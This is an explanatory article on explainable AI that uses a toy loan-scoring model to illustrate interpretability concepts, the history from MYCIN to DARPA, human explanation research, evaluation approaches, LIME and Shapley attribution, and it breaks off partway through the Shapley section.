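# Explainable AI: generating explanations and making complex decision models comprehensible

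## Complex decision models and the field that tries to explain them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research that tries to make the outputs of complex machine-learning models understandable to the people who build, use, supervise or are affected by them. Such models estimate whether a borrower will default, mark a shadow on an X-ray, rank job applicants or answer questions in prose. A *decision model* is a model whose output informs or determines a decision. Many of the most capable decision models produce individual outputs that nobody can explain in terms a person could check.

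A trained model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers start with a general form for the function and a set of past cases, such as loan applications with a record of who repaid. A training procedure then adjusts the parameters until the function fits those cases well, without anyone writing down the rules. In the simplest form, a weighted sum, each input has its own parameter. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) explain in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that the parameter's size shows how strongly the input moves the result, and its sign shows in which direction.

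Take a toy loan model that uses three facts about an applicant. *I* is 1 if the applicant has sufficient income and 0 otherwise, *D* is 1 if the applicant has low debt, and *H* is 1 if the applicant has a clean payment history. The score is

20 + 30*I* + 10*D* + 20(*I*×*H*)

and the lender approves at 70 or above. Ana has sufficient income and low debt but a blemished payment history, so Ana scores 20 + 30 + 10 = 60 and the lender refuses. Ben has more debt and a clean history, scores 20 + 30 + 20 = 70, and gets the loan. Only eight kinds of applicant exist, so the model's entire behaviour fits in a small table.

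| Applicant | Score without a clean history | Score with a clean history |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient income, high debt | 20 | 20 |
| Insufficient income, low debt | 30 | 30 |
| Sufficient income, high debt | 50 | 70 (Ben) |
| Sufficient income, low debt | 60 (Ana) | 80 |

The table shows that the lender approves exactly those applicants who have both sufficient income and a clean payment history. Low debt adds ten points but never changes an outcome. The last 20 points belong to income and payment history jointly, so a clean history adds nothing for an applicant without sufficient income. Even with only three inputs, there is no single answer to how much payment history counted.

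Larger models lose these advantages. Thirty yes-or-no inputs allow more than a billion kinds of applicant, too many to list in a table. A deep neural network passes its input through many layers of small units, each of which adds up weighted signals from the layer before and applies a nonlinear function to the total. It may contain millions of parameters, and a large language model contains billions. A developer can print every one of them, but a weight in the middle of the network connects one unnamed unit to another, and its effect on the output depends on the state of many other units for that input. The network therefore contains many interactions like the *I*×*H* term, but between unlabeled units. The inputs may not help either. Mumuni and Mumuni point out that a single pixel in an image gives no clue about the result. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models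 for High Stakes Decisions*, cites the psychologists' rule of thumb that a person can handle seven things at once, give or take two.

### Complexity and secrecy

Rudin defines a *black box* as a model that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. The standard proprietary example is COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates the risk that someone will be arrested after release. US courts use it in bail and parole decisions. The calculation uses more than 130 factors, which people type in from a survey. Rudin notes that if typists get 1% of the entries wrong, more than half of all surveys will contain at least one error (about 73%, if the errors are independent). A defendant who cannot see the calculation will have difficulty finding the error. The score also leaves out the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to factor that in themselves, but Rudin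 suspects that many do not know this.

The two kinds of opacity, secrecy and complexity, require different remedies. A court order or a better contract can end secrecy, but it cannot make a deep network simple. Anyone can download the parameters of an openly published language model and still not understand how it produces its output. Similarly, if a vendor disclosed a complex model it had sold to a bank, the bank could inspect the model but would still struggle to understand it.

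Opacity also depends on the person, according to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026). A model can be opaque to developers who cannot follow its computation, to a domain scientist who finds no scientific sense in it, or to a lay user who finds no common sense in it. So a black box is best understood as a model whose route from input to output a particular person cannot follow, whether because of complexity or secrecy. The toy loan model is a black box to Ana if the lender publishes nothing about it.

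### From advice to action

What an explanation can achieve depends on when a model enters the decision. Software that marks suspicious regions on a medical image or flags a card payment leaves the decision to a radiologist or fraud analyst, at least formally. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes a military example, in which intelligence analysts receive recommendations from systems that sift huge amounts of data. Many of the alarms are false, and the analysts must choose which to report and which to pursue. An explanation that arrives with an alarm can change that choice.

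A credit score or a ranking of job applicants leaves less room for human judgment. A recruiter who reads only the top twenty of five hundred ranked applications still formally decides on all five hundred. An online lender's system can even turn Ana down in seconds with no employee involved. Any explanation she gets then comes after the decision, and she can use it to contest the refusal or to apply again with better prospects.

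At the far end of the range, the output is an action, such as a vehicle driving a route or a software agent sending messages and changing files. Gunning and Aha describe an operator who must judge which missions to give an autonomous system, and so needs to know how it will behave next time. In their scheme, the explanation is a review after the mission. When an agent takes hundreds of small steps towards a goal, it is also not obvious which step was "the decision" that needs explaining.

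### Who asks, and what for

Ana's refusal raises different questions for different people. The developer wants to know whether the joint term for income and payment history reflects how borrowers behave or some accident in the data. A loan officer who can override the model wants to know whether it got this case wrong. Ana wants to know what to do now. A supervisory authority wants to know whether the lender's rule is lawful across all applicants, and has little interest in Ana's file itself.

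*Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) gives a similar list. Developers want to improve or debug the model, and business owners want to judge its capability and regulatory compliance before adopting it. People who make decisions with a model's help need to trust it appropriately. In practice, this means *appropriate reliance*, or following the model's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. People affected by the decisions want to contest the outcome or find *recourse*, a change they can make to obtain a different decision.

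Other papers divide the groups differently. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) uses users, developers, affected parties, regulators and deployers, which are the organisations that put a system to work. In an example from *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the deployer is a company that explains itself to the applicants it did not hire. Such a company typically lacks the knowledge to fix the system or remove its bias. One person can also belong to several groups at once. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) describes a hypothetical criminologist who builds a predictive tool, uses it for research and worries about its effect on society.

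Regulators and auditors tend to want formal, rigorous documentation, which *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns may conflict with the simplicity that end users want and the efficiency that developers want. A forty-page technical file might satisfy an auditor but be useless to Ana, who would be helped by a single sentence. The law in some places now requires organisations to explain certain decisions, so the choice of audience can have legal consequences.

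In practice, explanations have served engineers first. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) found through interviews that machine-learning engineers and data scientists were the main users of explanations of single outputs, which helped them audit models before release. Few of these explanations reached end users, and in some organisations explainability had become a formality. In *Position* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. About 62% had intended their explanations for people in machine learning, 50% for experts in another domain and 29% for non-experts, with several answers allowed. Only 9% named regulatory compliance as a goal. Seven in ten respondents worked in academia, so these figures are a poor guide to what banks or hospitals do.

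### From expert systems to DARPA

People wanted explanations from AI programs before today's complex models existed. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infections and antibiotics using if-then rules supplied by medical experts. One rule was roughly that if an organism stains gram-negative and is a coccus, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 in the program's measure of certainty) that it is *Neisseria*. MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. According to the MYCIN team's history, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the rule under consideration in the programming language LISP, and the group realised that showing the rule in English would partly justify the program's question to a doctor.

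*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how the mature version of MYCIN's explanation facility worked. Suppose MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor can type WHY, and the program prints the goal it is working towards (the category of the organism), the facts already established, and the rule that needs the missing fact. A second WHY moves up one level and explains why the program needs the category. HOW moves down and shows how the program established an earlier fact. The chain ends at something the doctor typed in, and the program then replies "You said so". To produce these answers, the program kept a tree of every goal it had pursued and every rule it had tried, noting which rules failed and why.

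In a later survey, reported in the MYCIN team's history, 200 physicians ranked good explanations as the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation system. But Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981) identified a gap in the explanations. A trace of the rules can show what a program did but not why that was reasonable, because the knowledge that justifies a rule is needed only to write the program and never enters the code. The MYCIN team ran into the same problem when they tried to use the system to teach students. They also collected simple questions that could mean four or five different things, depending on what the person asking already knew.

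Learned models such as random forests and neural networks could not provide even a trace of the rules they applied, because they have no list of expert rules to print and their intermediate steps have no names. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) attributes the abbreviation XAI to van Lent and colleagues in 2004, but it caught on only after DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, took it up. In its 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, DARPA asked for techniques that would let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the coming generation of AI systems. The four-year programme began in May 2017. Eleven teams developed explainable models and interfaces, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation.

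Gunning and Aha describe three strategies that DARPA had in mind. *Deep explanation* meant altering neural networks so that they learn more explainable features, or training a second network to generate explanations. *Interpretable models* meant learning models with a more readable structure from the start, such as lists of rules. *Model induction* meant experimenting on a finished model from the outside to infer a simpler approximation of it. The programme also insisted that no automatic score could show whether an explanation worked, and it required teams to run experiments in which people did a task with full explanations, with partial explanations, without explanations, and with a conventional system that offered none.

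Gunning and Aha illustrate the problem with a graph of performance against explainability, which they call notional. It shows deep learning as the best-performing and least explainable method, and decision trees as the reverse. Rudin criticises the version in DARPA's call because it has no data behind it and no scale on either axis. On structured data with meaningful inputs, Rudin argues, simple and complex models often perform about equally well after proper preparation. The graph implies that accuracy requires black boxes, which then have to be explained, but if Rudin is right, many lenders and courts never needed them. Afroogh and colleagues judge that DARPA's programme pushed after-the-fact explanation into the mainstream and gave less attention to interpretable architectures, even though they were among its three strategies.

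### Sorting the methods

Mumuni and Mumuni define three terms used throughout the literature. A *post-hoc* explanation comes from a separate procedure applied after the model has finished training. An *ante-hoc* explanation is built into the model's design. Post-hoc methods have the practical advantage that they leave the model unchanged, but their explanations may not follow the reasons that produced the output. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation represents what the model computes.

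A *local* explanation accounts for one output, such as "The lender refused Ana for lack of a clean payment history." A *global* explanation accounts for the model's overall behaviour, such as "The lender approves applicants who have both sufficient income and a clean history." This global explanation is complete for the toy model, but global explanations of real models almost never are.

*Model-agnostic* methods work on any model because they use only its inputs and outputs. Someone with no access to the loan formula could resubmit Ana's application with a clean payment history, see the score rise from 60 to 80, and conclude that the history had made the difference. *Model-specific* methods rely on the internals of one type of model, so they can capture more detail but do not transfer to other types. Resubmitting the application is a post-hoc, local and model-agnostic method. It would work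 equally well on either a secret model or a complicated one, which partly explains why probing models from outside became so popular.

### What researchers now study

Moshkovitz and colleagues, who argue that the field should prioritize its foundations over ad-hoc new methods, also surveyed its recent papers. They collected papers from 2023 and 2024 at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the main machine-learning conferences, and their tally also includes ICLR 2025. They used a keyword search of the abstracts and a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to identify 617 papers on explainability, then had the model answer twenty yes-or-no questions about each paper's claims.

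*Feature attribution* scores each input by how much it contributed to an output. For images, the result is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered. *Data attribution* traces an output back to examples in the training data. *Concept-based explanations* describe how a model works using ideas that people recognise, and *mechanistic interpretability* tries to identify which parts of a network carry out each step of the computation. The topics overlap, so their shares do not add up to 100%.

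| What the paper claims | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Proposes a new method | 77% |
| Tests the faithfulness of explanations | 56% |
| Mainly studies models that are interpretable by construction | 50% |
| Is mainly about concept-based explanations | 31% |
| Mainly studies post-hoc explanations of black boxes | 25% |
| Is mainly about mechanistic interpretability | 19% |
| Is mainly about feature attribution or saliency maps | 18% |
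| Proposes a new way to measure explanations | 17% |
| Contains a formal definition of explainability or interpretability | 11% |
| Includes a user study | 11% |
| Is mainly about data attribution | 2–3% |

The figures are rough. The team checked the language model's answers by hand for 25 randomly chosen pairs of paper and question and agreed with 88% of them, but with so small a sample the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. The 50% for interpretable models looks especially odd given Mumuni and Mumuni's statement that most XAI techniques are post-hoc. One likely reason is the wording. Researchers who analyse the inside of a trained network may well not describe their work as offering "post-hoc explanations of black-box machine learning models", and authors use the word "interpretable" loosely.

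The methods researchers study have also diverged from those practitioners use. Of the 34 people in the practitioner survey, 71% had used feature attribution and 12% had used mechanistic interpretability, yet feature attribution was the main subject of fewer than one in five research papers. Respondents most often chose their method because it was easy to implement (53%) or popular (47%), while 29% cited rigorous research behind it.

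The low shares for definitions and user studies seem to extend beyond the three conferences. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked the same questions about papers from the 2025 meetings of CVPR, on computer vision, and ACL, on language processing. The share with user studies was higher, at nearly one in five, but the share that formally defined their goal was lower, at 4% for ACL and zero for CVPR.

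## What counts as an explanation and what makes a model comprehensible

Researchers give *interpretable* and *explainable* several different meanings and often use one word to mean the other. Mumuni and Mumuni say they use the two "loosely and interchangeably", and Miller (2017) equates them in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, notes that papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretability and vice versa, which makes the literature hard to follow even for specialists.

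Explanation and comprehensibility involve at least six notions, and a lender can achieve one without the others. The examples in the table come from the toy model that rejects Ana's loan application.

| Notion | Meaning | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | How much information people can get about a model's workings and training data | The lender publishes the formula |
| Interpretability | How easily a person can follow the model directly | Anyone who can add can work out a score |
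| Explanation | Information meant to let someone understand an output or a model | A letter tells Ana that her payment history made the difference |
| Understanding | A state of mind: a mental model good enough to reason with | Ana can tell which of her friends the lender would approve |
| Comprehensibility | How well a particular person can understand the model or decision for a particular purpose | Ana can work out whether paying off debt would help |
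| Justification | Reasons why the decision was a good one | Evidence that people with blemished histories repay less often |

The lender can give Ana an explanation without her coming to understand it. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) distinguish explanation from understanding in *Interpretable to Whom?*, and *GFGE* (2026) adds that two people may interpret the same display differently. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) defines understanding as having a mental model that helps a person predict and compress what happens in some domain. By this definition, explaining is an attempt to pass such a model on to someone else, and it can fail even when every word is true.

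Justification differs from the other concepts because it concerns the merits of the decision. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, argues that when a system rejects a credit card applicant who then asks "why?", the applicant wants not only a list of causes but also reasons that would make the rejection acceptable.

### Lipton's four meanings of interpretability

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that researchers routinely called models interpretable without defining the word. Lipton concluded that they had no shared, unwritten definition and that their claims were therefore "quasi-scientific", and then distinguished several things they might mean by the term.

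*Simulatability* means that a person can take a model's inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The toy loan model meets this standard easily. Decision trees are less clear-cut, because the whole tree can be enormous while any single case follows only one path through it. A tree with twenty yes-or-no questions on every path can have more than a million endpoints. A loan officer could trace Ana's path in a minute but could never understand the whole tree.

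*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Lipton warns that the weights of a linear model, which seem to have such meanings, can be fragile. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and weak immunity. Someone who reads a positive weight as "vaccination raises the risk" would reach a false medical conclusion despite reading the parameter correctly.

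*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For linear models, training provably converges to a unique solution, even on unseen data. Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep networks.

The fourth meaning, *post-hoc interpretability*, covers explanations such as a sentence, a picture or a set of similar past cases. Lipton points out that this is the only kind of interpretability humans have. Nobody can simulate a loan officer's brain, yet people accept a loan officer's account of a decision. The risk is that the account and the decision may come from separate processes. In one system Lipton describes, one model chose actions in a game while another learned to produce explanations like those human players had given. Its explanations could sound sensible without reflecting how the first model chose its actions.

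These distinctions undermine the popular claim that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. The training procedure for linear models is better understood, but nobody can simulate a linear model with thousands of inputs. To match a network's accuracy, linear models also often need heavily processed inputs that have no everyday meaning. A compact network could be easier to follow than a long, unwieldy list of rules. Lipton advises anyone who calls a model interpretable to say in which sense, and then to show that the model is interpretable in that sense.

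### How people explain things to each other

Lipton's categories are mostly about models. Miller instead surveyed how people explain things, drawing on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He criticized AI researchers for relying mostly on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, although the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what helps a layperson.

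Miller's most important finding is that explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they don't state the alternative. For example, "Because she was hot" answers the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" if the alternative was leaving the door closed, but not if it was turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either action. Philosophers call the event that occurred the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*.

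Ana's question has several possible foils. She may want to know why the lender refused her rather than approving her, why it refused her and approved Ben, or why it refused her this year after approving her last year. If she is comparing herself with Ben, the answer is that he has a clean payment history. Income doesn't explain the difference, since both have enough, and neither does debt, since Ana's is lower and that counts in her favour. A comparison with last year needs a different answer, about what has changed since then.

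A contrastive answer is often easier to give than a full one, because the explainer needs to cite only a difference between the two cases. But it is difficult for software to find out which foil the person has in mind. One suggestion in the literature Miller reviews is to use the normal case as the foil, so that a patient who asks about a diagnosis gets a comparison with a typical healthy person. The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber disagree that every why-question has a hidden foil. They hold that people sometimes ask out of curiosity how a fact came about, and then they need the whole causal chain.

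People also select only some of an event's causes when they explain it. Miller cites a story about a fatal car accident that psychologists used in experiments. The story is only a few paragraphs long, yet a diagram of its causal structure contains more than 20 events and 30 causes. When people explain such an accident, they pick out one or two causes and tend to favour those that were abnormal or under someone's control. How probable a cause is matters less than one might expect. Oxygen in the atmosphere was certainly a cause of the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, but a faulty seal is the better explanation because everyone already knows about the oxygen. Statistics alone do not satisfy people either. A student who asks why she got 50% in an exam learns little from hearing that most of the class got about 50%.

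People explain things within a conversation. The psychologist Denis Hilton argued that explainers follow the ordinary rules of cooperative talk: they say what they believe to be true, keep to what bears on the question, and leave out what the listener already knows or doesn't need. The listener can then ask again. MYCIN, which let users ask WHY repeatedly, came closer to this than a chart of input weights does. Miller concludes that displaying the causes of an output is *causal attribution*, and that a lay user who gets only this has to work out the rest of the explanation alone.

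Some of the evidence Miller reports suggests that shorter explanations are not always better. In an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues, people received song recommendations with explanations that varied in soundness (whether they were correct) and completeness (whether they covered all the causes). Explanations that were both sound and complete produced the best mental models, though they required more effort from users. Sound but incomplete explanations were the least popular and prompted the most requests for clarification.

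Miller also suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if the aim is to win someone's trust. But Lipton warns that developers who tune explanations until people like them may end up, deliberately or not, with plausible but misleading ones. Lipton notes that human institutions already give such explanations when they attribute admissions decisions to virtues like "leadership" that disguise discrimination.

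### Where the notions come apart

Suppose the lender replaces the toy model with a linear formula of 5,000 terms and publishes every weight. The formula is now fully transparent, but at five seconds a term, Ana would need about seven hours to check her own score, and she would still have no overall picture of the model. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) argues more generally that even for an accurate interpretable model, a *complete* explanation would usually be more than a human could understand. Some questions about the formula are still easy to answer. If one of the inputs is the number of late payments, Ana can look up its weight and see how many points each late payment takes off her score, regardless of the other 4,999 terms. A regulator who wants to know whether the formula as a whole disadvantages some group can't find out by looking up a single weight.

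Suppose the lender keeps the toy model and tells Ana that she has too much debt. She understands this explanation immediately, but it is false. She might spend a year paying off what little she owes and still score 60.

Other falsehoods do less harm. If Ana believes that a clean history adds 20 points for everybody, she is wrong about applicants without sufficient income, for whom it adds nothing. But those applicants would fall short of 70 even with the extra points, so she would still predict every decision correctly. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that strictly true explanations are impossible for many machine-learning models, so the field should relax its demand for them and ask what gives people understanding. Ana's simplified rule supports this view, but only while the approval threshold stays at 70. If the lender lowered it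 to 50, she would expect an approval for someone with insufficient income, low debt and a clean history, but the lender would refuse because the true score is 30. How much falsehood is acceptable in an explanation therefore depends on what people will use it for. Tests of faithfulness check whether a given explanation matches its model at all.

An explanation can also accurately describe a model that is wrong about the world. Lipton describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients as lower risk if they also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and more of them had survived. "Low risk, because the patient has asthma" would be an accurate account of the model's reasoning, but a hospital that gave those patients less care because of it would remove the treatment that had helped them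 survive. Afroogh and colleagues note that explanations in XAI generally concern how a model works, "not how the world works". The explanation was still useful here because a doctor could spot the problem by reading it, but doing so required medical knowledge that the explanation did not contain.

### Three true answers to Ana's question

The developer, the loan officer and Ana can all ask why the model refused her, and each needs a different answer.

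The developer needs to know that the joint term for income and payment history added nothing to Ana's score, and that training set this term at 20 points because of a pattern in past repayments. The developer can then examine those records. The loan officer needs to know that the blemish alone decided the case, and that the model records payment history only as clean or not. The officer may know that Ana missed one payment while she was in hospital, which the score could not reflect. Ana needs to know that a clean history would have got her the loan and that reducing her debt would not. She would also like to know how long a blemish lasts, which the formula does not include.

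*Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) analyses a similar loan system and sorts the questions people ask about it by type. A bank teller asks *what* the system does, for example which format to use when entering a date of birth. The employee who makes the decision has to know that an output of 0.794 means high risk, and an examiner asks whether the system has learned to associate a foreign birthplace with risk. Both are *why*-questions in Zednik's sense, because they concern what the numbers correspond to in the world. Engineers who must change the system also ask *how* it computes its results. Zednik concludes that for many people, making a black box transparent involves examining the environment the model learned from more than the model's internals.

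The people asking these questions can also have conflicting interests. Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may not want applicants to understand its model too well, in case they game it. Lipton gives an example from real credit scores, where people can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits, even though this doesn't make them more able to repay.

### A relation between model, person and purpose

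Comprehensibility depends on the person as well as the model, since the same model can be clear to one person and opaque to another. Zednik builds on a definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who calls a system opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the facts the person would need to explain what it does. Which facts are relevant depends on what the person is trying to do, so comprehensibility also depends on purpose. The time available matters too, since a doctor at the bedside has a minute to take in an explanation, while a scientist may have days.

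Studies of users and practitioners also suggest that comprehensibility depends partly on the person receiving the explanation. *See What I Mean?* (2025) groups the influences on how well someone understands an explanation into its display, the person's goals and the person's knowledge. In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) found that what industry practitioners counted as interpretable depended on their role in the organisation, and that colleagues negotiated it with each other.

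*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) puts the relation into mathematics. Let *m* be the model, *h* the user's own way of reasoning, and τ a translation from the model's terms into the user's. The model is interpretable for that user if, for every input *x*,

*h*(τ(*x*)) = τ(*m*(*x*))

The equation holds if the user gets the same result by translating the input and reasoning about it as by translating the model's output. Changing *h* can change whether the same model counts as interpretable. The equation rarely holds for every input, so interpretability comes in degrees. Large models also have too many possible inputs to check the equation by brute force.

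*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) adds conditions for users with limited time and memory. Each concept must mean the same thing in the model as it does to the user, the concepts must fully determine the output, and the model must combine them in ways the user can manage. The first condition is easy to overlook. Ana may think a clean history means never having defaulted, while in the lender's data it means never having paid late.

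### Is there anything left to measure?

One objection to the relational view is that if comprehensibility varies with the person and the purpose, "model A is more comprehensible than model B" is neither true nor false until someone specifies both. A result from students in a laboratory may then have no bearing on loan officers. *GFGE* concedes that its own observer-relative definitions are not "measurement scales".

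The philosopher Maya Krishnan goes further in *Against Interpretability*, summarised in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022). Krishnan argues that the concept of interpretability is neither clear nor technically implementable, and that people who want it mostly as a means to other ends, such as fairness, should pursue those ends directly with whatever tools work.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) gave the classic reply in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, before Krishnan's argument had reached many machine-learning researchers. They accept part of the argument. Where researchers can define exactly what they mean by fairness or privacy, they can test for it without any explanation, and a machine that sorts letters by postal code needs none either. Explanations are needed when the problem is *incomplete*, meaning that nobody can list in advance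 every way a system might fail or discriminate. An explanation then gives people a chance to notice something they had not thought to test for.

Doshi-Velez and Kim criticise the habit of judging interpretability by "you'll know it when you see it" and propose three levels of evaluation that differ in how precisely they specify the person and the task.

- **Application-grounded evaluation** uses real users and real tasks. Loan officers might review actual applications with and without explanations, while researchers count the errors they catch. A good comparison is how much an explanation written by a human expert would have helped.
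- **Human-grounded evaluation** uses simplified tasks, often with laypeople, who are cheaper and easier to recruit. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input (*forward simulation*), or say what would have to change for the model to give a different output.
- **Functionally-grounded evaluation** uses no people. Researchers calculate a stand-in for quality, such as the depth of a decision tree, ideally one that earlier experiments with people have validated.

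The simpler levels of evaluation are useful only if they predict results at the more demanding ones, and Doshi-Velez and Kim treat this as an open empirical question. They imagine a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns, and people's performance in each cell. If a few factors, such as time pressure or expertise, explained most of the pattern, results would carry over from one setting to another and the objection would be much weaker. They acknowledge that filling in the table would be expensive, since every cell needs an experiment in a real application.

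Smaller attempts to measure understanding show how difficult this is. *A Measure Based Generalizable Approach to Understandability* (2025) proposes splitting understandability into six dimensions, including memory demands and logical consistency, and borrowing measures for them from fields such as software engineering and psychology. *Bridging the Dual Nature* (2026) tested whether people knew facts about a game and whether they could apply them. The questions within each test were not very consistent with one another. On a standard index of consistency, where the maximum is 1 and researchers usually want at least 0.7, the factual questions scored 0.65 and the practical ones 0.49.

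In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested one link between the levels directly. They showed 200 people wavy curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, depending on whether one stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley. Other peaks and valleys of similar size hid the important one, so participants had to rely on highlighting meant to show which part of the curve the AI had used. For some participants the highlighting was fully correct, and for others the researchers shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right place. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answers for 20 new curves.

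| Correctness of the highlighting | Average share of correct predictions (chance = 50%) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69% |
| 85% | 62% |
| 70% | 54% |
| 55% | 52% |

So a functional score carries some information about human understanding, but not equally across its range. Below 70% correctness, understanding had little further to fall, and the experiment was inconclusive about whether a drop from 100% to 85% matters. The task was artificial and tested only one style of explanation, so these thresholds may not apply elsewhere.

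Asking people whether they understood was a poor substitute for testing them. At 55% correctness, where participants did barely better than chance, 37% still agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With fully correct highlighting, 23 of 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the answers, but only 12 of them could name the rule. Some of the other 11 may have known it but failed to put it into words. The rest, like Ana with her simplified rule, were perhaps predicting the decisions from a mistaken idea of how the model makes them.

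## Explaining a decision by the weight of each input

The idea behind feature attribution comes from linear models, where each input's share in the output can be read almost directly from the formula. If the lender's formula were 20 + 30*I* + 10*D* + 20*H*, a clean payment history would be worth 20 points to everyone who had one, and Ana could check her score by adding up the terms. But Mumuni and Mumuni point out that even in a linear model, when inputs are correlated, a coefficient no longer shows what its input contributes. If income and debt rise and fall together in the training data, training can shift points from one to the other and still fit the records about equally well.

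With the lender's actual formula, someone also has to decide whether to attribute Ben's 20 joint points to income or payment history. Attribution methods differ mainly in how they assign joint points and in what they compare the applicant with.

### Imitating the model with a simpler one

One approach is to build a *surrogate model*, a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one, and read the surrogate's weights. Suppose a consumer group can submit applications to the lender's system but cannot see the formula. It submits all eight kinds of application and looks for the weighted sum with the smallest total squared error. The answer is

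15 + 40*I* + 10*D* + 10*H*

The fitted weighted sum explains about 95% of the variance in the scores and misses each one by exactly five points. It gives Ana and Ben 65 each, although their real scores are ten points apart, and so wrongly predicts a refusal for Ben. It also gives low debt the same weight as a clean history, although debt never changes an outcome. A weighted sum cannot represent a bonus that depends on another input, so the fit spreads the 20-point bonus over income and history and lowers the starting value to compensate.

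Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method that imitates the model only for inputs close to the case being explained.

1. Describe the input as a list of parts that people recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. Each part is either present (1) or absent (0).
2. Make thousands of altered copies by removing parts at random. For an image, this means greying out patches.
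3. Run the model on every copy and record its outputs.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. Select a small number of parts, *K*, and fit a weighted sum of those parts to the recorded outputs.

In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate *g* that minimises

Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))² + Ω(*g*)

where *f* is the model, *z* is an altered copy and *z*′ is its list of ones and zeros. The closeness weight is π(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the copy's distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. The last term, Ω, penalises complexity, and here it simply forbids more than *K* non-zero weights. Finding the best *K* parts exactly would take too long, so LIME picks them with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes small weights to zero.

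The consumer group's fit left out the fourth step because it counted all eight applications equally. If the group instead divides an application's weight by three for each fact that differs from Ana's, the best fit becomes 16.25 + 35*I* + 10*D* + 15*H*, so the weight on payment history rises from 10 to 15. For an applicant with insufficient income and a blemished history, the same procedure gives payment history a weight of only 5. As the neighbourhood shrinks further, the two weights approach 20 and 0, the true effects for these two applicants. LIME can therefore detect local differences that a global surrogate averages away, but the result depends on σ, and the lender's model does not determine what σ should be.

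Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models simple enough for them to know which inputs mattered. They trained classifiers of book and DVD reviews that used at most ten words for any one review, and LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of those words on average. LIME also revealed a flaw in a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier was right 94% of the time on held-out posts, but it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

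The best-known experiment in "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, used a classifier deliberately trained on 20 photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The researchers showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow that it had labelled a wolf. Ten students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing the image patches that LIME highlighted, three students trusted the model and 25 mentioned snow. The same students answered both times, so a second look at the photos may account for some of the change.

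LIME's inventors acknowledged its limits. If a model labels sepia-toned photos "retro", no set of present or absent patches can explain why. If the model is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained, no weighted sum will fit it well. LIME can at least measure how poorly its surrogate fits the altered copies, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users that figure.

### Dividing the credit

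The other main approach starts from a rule for sharing credit. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how the members of a team should divide what they earn together when each member's contribution depends on who else is on the team. When the rule is applied to a model, the inputs are the team members and the output is what they earn. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes the rule as adding the inputs one at a time, measuring how much each one changes the output, and averaging each input's changes over all possible orders.

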